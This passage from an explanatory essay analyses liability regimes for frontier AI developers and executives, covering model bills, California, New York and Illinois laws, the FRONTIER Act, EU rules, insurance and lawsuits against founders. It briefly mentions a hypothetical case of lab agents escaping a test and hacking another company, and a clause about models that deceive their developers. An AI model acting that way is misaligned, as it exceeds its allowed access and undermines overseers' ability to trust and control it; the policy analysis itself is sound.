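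Aguirre hopes companies would respond by not building full AGI until they could make it safe, since their own leaders would be at risk. The safe harbor would also let a developer that gave up autonomous systems keep some of the gains, because it could still sell very capable models that only answered questions. But developers now compete largely on agents, and one upgrade could turn a weak assistant into a highly capable one. Someone would have to decide when it no longer qualified for the safe harbor, and a criminal court would need a very clear threshold.

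Besides liability, Aguirre's plan would let judges halt dangerous work and would cap the computation used for any model at 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in most American bills. Lawmakers could clarify liability faster than they could regulate, but Aguirre thinks regulation is ultimately the right way to prevent large-scale harm.

The Future of Life Institute published its model bill for state legislatures in July 2026. The bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and its definition of a developer includes anyone who controls one through day-to-day managerial authority over building, testing or releasing models. A chief executive could therefore be liable for a catastrophe without having been careless. The bill would exempt passive investors and board members who do not manage the work. Liability would be joint and several, so victims could collect the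 whole amount from any one responsible party.

This law is frightening for an ordinary manager but only weakly deters a rich founder in a race. In the two-developer example, going fast gains the founder $300 million and raises the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points. Even if every catastrophe led to personal liability, the founder would need to have more than $7.5 billion at stake for the added expected loss to exceed the gain. For a founder with $2 billion outside the company, that expected loss would be $80 million.

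The model bill also does not cover smaller accidents. Nobody would be liable under it in the hypothetical case of the laboratory whose agents hacked another company, unless the hack did more than $1 billion of damage, disrupted critical infrastructure, or killed or injured hundreds of people. The bill is tougher on open-weight models. A developer that released a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model or its descendants caused. This would give developers a strong reason not to release weights.

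*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would punish people for building superintelligence whether or not it harmed anyone. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Individuals who tried to get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the bill's summary calls the "corporate death penalty". After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Associated Press article *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

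A ban would change the race more than any damages award could, because the winner would not be allowed to keep what it built. But the bill's summary defines superintelligence loosely. A system qualifies if it matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and lawyers could argue for years about whether a particular model did. Engineers as well as chief executives could face prison. Because the crime is vague and the sentence is long, the bill would probably make people very cautious, which is roughly what its sponsors want. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, but the Associated Press reports that it is unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans control.

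### From a sworn certificate to company fines

California came closest to making AI executives certify compliance with safety rules under penalty of perjury. Early drafts of SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required this certification each year from developers of the largest models, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Perjury in California carries up to four years in prison, but it requires a statement that the signer knows to be false, so critics exaggerated when they claimed that founders could be jailed for failing to predict how people would misuse a model.

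Legislators removed the perjury penalty in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, objecting that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them. The final version would still have fined companies up to 10 percent of the computing cost of training the model for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a training run with $1 billion in computing costs, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million.

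A year later Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act, which required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. California's law calls for internal governance practices, but no named manager faces a penalty if those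 practices fail.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, focuses more on who is in charge. It requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must assess whether the company has put senior people in charge of its safety framework and given them enough power to carry it out. Victims might later use the audit to find out who was responsible. But only the lead auditor has to sign it, so a chief executive can still avoid putting anything in writing.

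Illinois's SB 315 has the same maximum fines as New York's law, and only the Illinois attorney general can enforce it (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Victims cannot sue a developer for breaking the Act, though they can still bring ordinary negligence claims. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July 2026 and argued that Congress should pass similar legislation (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

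These fines are far too small to slow a race. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so it took in $3 million, the maximum fine in Illinois, about every 48 minutes. In the two-developer example, if inspectors catch half of all skipped tests, a developer slows down only if the penalty is at least $60 billion, which is 20,000 times the Illinois maximum.

The European Union's AI Act allows larger fines on developers of general-purpose models, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $33 billion in revenue could be fined about $1 billion, one-sixtieth of the amount needed in the example. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. A developer that expected to lose its European customers for several months would have much more reason to finish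 its tests.

State laws could do more by exposing problems early, but their definitions may exclude the most useful warnings. Under SB 315, a developer that loses control of a model must report it only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If agents escaped from a test and hacked another company without deceiving anyone, the developer might not have to tell the state.

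The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still because it has no penalties, but the companies' promises could have some legal effect. If a company falsely told investors that it had carried out the promised audits, those investors might sue it for fraud.

Chinese law goes further in penalizing managers. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, regulators can fine the people directly responsible for a serious breach up to 1 million yuan, or about $140,000, and temporarily bar them from senior posts. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services apply the same penalties. These penalties cover only the mishandling of personal data, so they would not restrain a laboratory that handled data carefully but was reckless in other ways.

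### Prison for defying a federal order

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House, takes a narrower approach to criminal liability. The secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order could last 90 days and be renewed. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke one, or willfully directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to 10 years.

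Ten million dollars is about a ninth of Anthropic's average daily revenue, so a company might choose to pay. Prison for defying an order is a more serious threat, and it avoids some of the problems with punishing executives. An executive who has received an order naming a particular model cannot plead ignorance, and one who makes an honest mistake about a model's safety commits no crime. If prosecutors convicted 90 percent of the people who defied an order, prison would have to feel as bad as losing $333 million to deter the founder in the two-developer example. A sanction that follows only half of all catastrophes would have to feel as bad as losing $15 billion.

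The weakness is that an official has to act in time. In the laboratory break-in, running the first test would not have been a crime under the FRONTIER Act, because the government had not yet ordered the laboratory to stop. Officials may also not know about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. The bill addresses this by requiring developers to report any loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt, and to send the government regular assessments of the risks from internal use.

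The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed organization to check their work at least every six months. The organization would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This standard worries me in a race, because a developer that expected its next model to cure diseases could argue that the benefits justified a substantial chance of disaster.

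In September 2026, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would give developers a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

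A duty of care sounds like negligence, but the details could make it stronger or weaker than existing law. If the bill let only the government enforce the duty and also overrode state liability rules, victims could have fewer rights than they do now. The senators had not published a text by mid-September, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

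### Bills on who pays after an accident

Other bills would change companies' liability to the people they harm, rather than executives' personal liability. The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, from Senators Durbin and Hawley, would classify AI systems as products. People harmed by a defective design or a missing warning could then sue the developer in federal court, as could the US attorney general and state attorneys general. Companies that deploy someone else's system would be liable if they substantially modified or intentionally misused it.

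The AI LEAD Act would classify AI models as products, rejecting the argument developers now make in court that product liability law does not apply to software like theirs. It would therefore matter most for common accidents, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm. It would do less about a trillion-dollar catastrophe, because it would not increase the developer's ability to pay damages.

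EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

By contrast, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026), which the Illinois General Assembly considered, would shield developers from liability for some of the worst harms unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. The shield would apply when a model helped someone create or use a weapon of mass destruction, or acted on its own in a way that would be a crime for a human, and the harm included at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model,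 and publish a report on the model.

Under that threshold, a developer whose carelessly tested agent did $900 million of damage in a cyberattack could be liable for all of it, but might owe nothing if the damage were $1.1 billion. In the two-developer example, a developer that can pay $500 billion gains $10 billion by going fast. If a court considered going fast careless but not reckless, SB 3444 would raise that gain to $30 billion by removing the expected damages.

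OpenAI backed the bill, and Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI defended the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anat Lior told Munis that courts usually disregard a company's state of mind when its activity is highly dangerous, so requiring proof of recklessness holds developers to a very low standard. Weil, who has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

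Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable for certain harms to children. Both companies had commercial reasons for their positions, since OpenAI would gain from a liability shield and Anthropic, which sells itself as the more careful developer, could hope that stricter rules would burden its rivals more. In July, Illinois enacted a third bill, SB 315, which requires the safety plans and incident reports that Anthropic wanted but does not create new liability for catastrophes.

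### How the measures treat insurance

None of these measures requires frontier developers to insure against catastrophe, and two could hinder such a requirement.

| Measure | Status | Individuals it could punish | What triggers the sanction | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's plan | Proposal | Executives, in some cases | Mostly harm | Not required |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Proposal for states | Anyone with day-to-day managerial control | Catastrophic harm | Not required, and the bill might void it |
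| Sanders and Casar's ban | Bill announced in September 2026 | Anyone who breaks it | Conduct | Not in the summary |
| SB 1047, early drafts | Perjury penalty removed, then bill vetoed in 2024 | Officer who signed a false certificate | Conduct | Not required |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Enacted | None | Conduct | Not required |
| SB 3444 | Introduced in February 2026 | None | Removes some liability for harm | Not required |
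| AI LEAD Act | Bill | None named | Harm | Not required |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Anyone who willfully defies an emergency order | Conduct | Not required, and the bill might block state rules |
| Senate duty of care | Talks stalled in September 2026 | None reported | Conduct | None reported |
| EU AI Act | In force | None | Conduct | Not required |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None | No sanction | Not required |

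Any federal bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Developers often use contracts to make their customers pay for harm. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would void any agreement that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify one for a catastrophe. An insurance policy is also an agreement to indemnify, so the clause, read literally, might void both a developer's liability cover and its chief executive's D&O insurance. A court might decide that the clause applied only to customers, but insurers would hesitate to sell a policy whose validity was in doubt. The clause would still let a company pay its chief executive's damages, since the company is itself a frontier developer. A legislature that wanted to combine the bill with compulsory insurance would have to rewrite this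 clause.

The problem with the FRONTIER Act is that it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: disclosing catastrophic risks, reporting incidents, and outside assessment of safety. The third area includes any requirement to get outside approval before building or releasing a model. A state could probably still make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, because liability is not one of those areas. But if a state required insurance and let insurers inspect models and refuse cover, developers could argue that the insurer's consent counts as outside approval.

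The licensed organizations in the bill resemble the hired auditors that Weil would replace with insurers. Each developer would choose and pay its own organization, which would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. But the organization could lose its license, and it would have to send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time. Those rules would give it some reason to be strict even without money at stake.

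The new reporting rules may still help insurers, who complain of having too little information, though insurers will not directly see most of what is reported. Illinois will keep incident reports confidential and produce only anonymized totals, starting by January 2029. But developers must keep the full audit reports, and an insurer could refuse to offer cover until it has read them.

### Lawsuits against founders and chief executives

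Some victims have already sued AI executives personally under existing law. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose chatbots imitate fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google and the start-up's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The founders had moved to Google two months earlier under a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, so a judgment against the start-up alone might not have reduced their gains.

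In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies and the founders agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the founders were personally responsible for the product's design.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, is more closely connected to racing. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman after their 16-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint alleges that Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google announcement by a day, cutting months of planned safety testing to one week. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that the teenager misused the product.

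If the allegation is true, Altman's position resembles that of the chief executive in the hypothetical break-in, who moved a release date without ordering anything unsafe. The Raines would have to show that Altman did more than run the company, for example that he overruled staff who had asked for more time. Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 also named Altman, as did one filed in December by the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT. The Adams complaint alleges that Altman personally overrode safety objections.

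Personal claims against executives are easier to prove when a specific act is itself unlawful. In January 2026, music publishers sued Anthropic for copyright infringement and named co-founders Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann as defendants over the company's alleged downloading of pirated works. A plaintiff in such a case has to connect an executive to the copying, but does not have to prove that a release date was unreasonable.

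No court appears to have held an AI executive personally liable for harm that a model caused. Even if one did, the damages would probably have little effect on someone as rich as Sam Altman, and the company could often pay them. Lawsuits may influence executives more by making them hand over messages and testify about why they released a model when they did. An executive who expects that might allow another month of testing, or might instead stop discussing release dates in writing.
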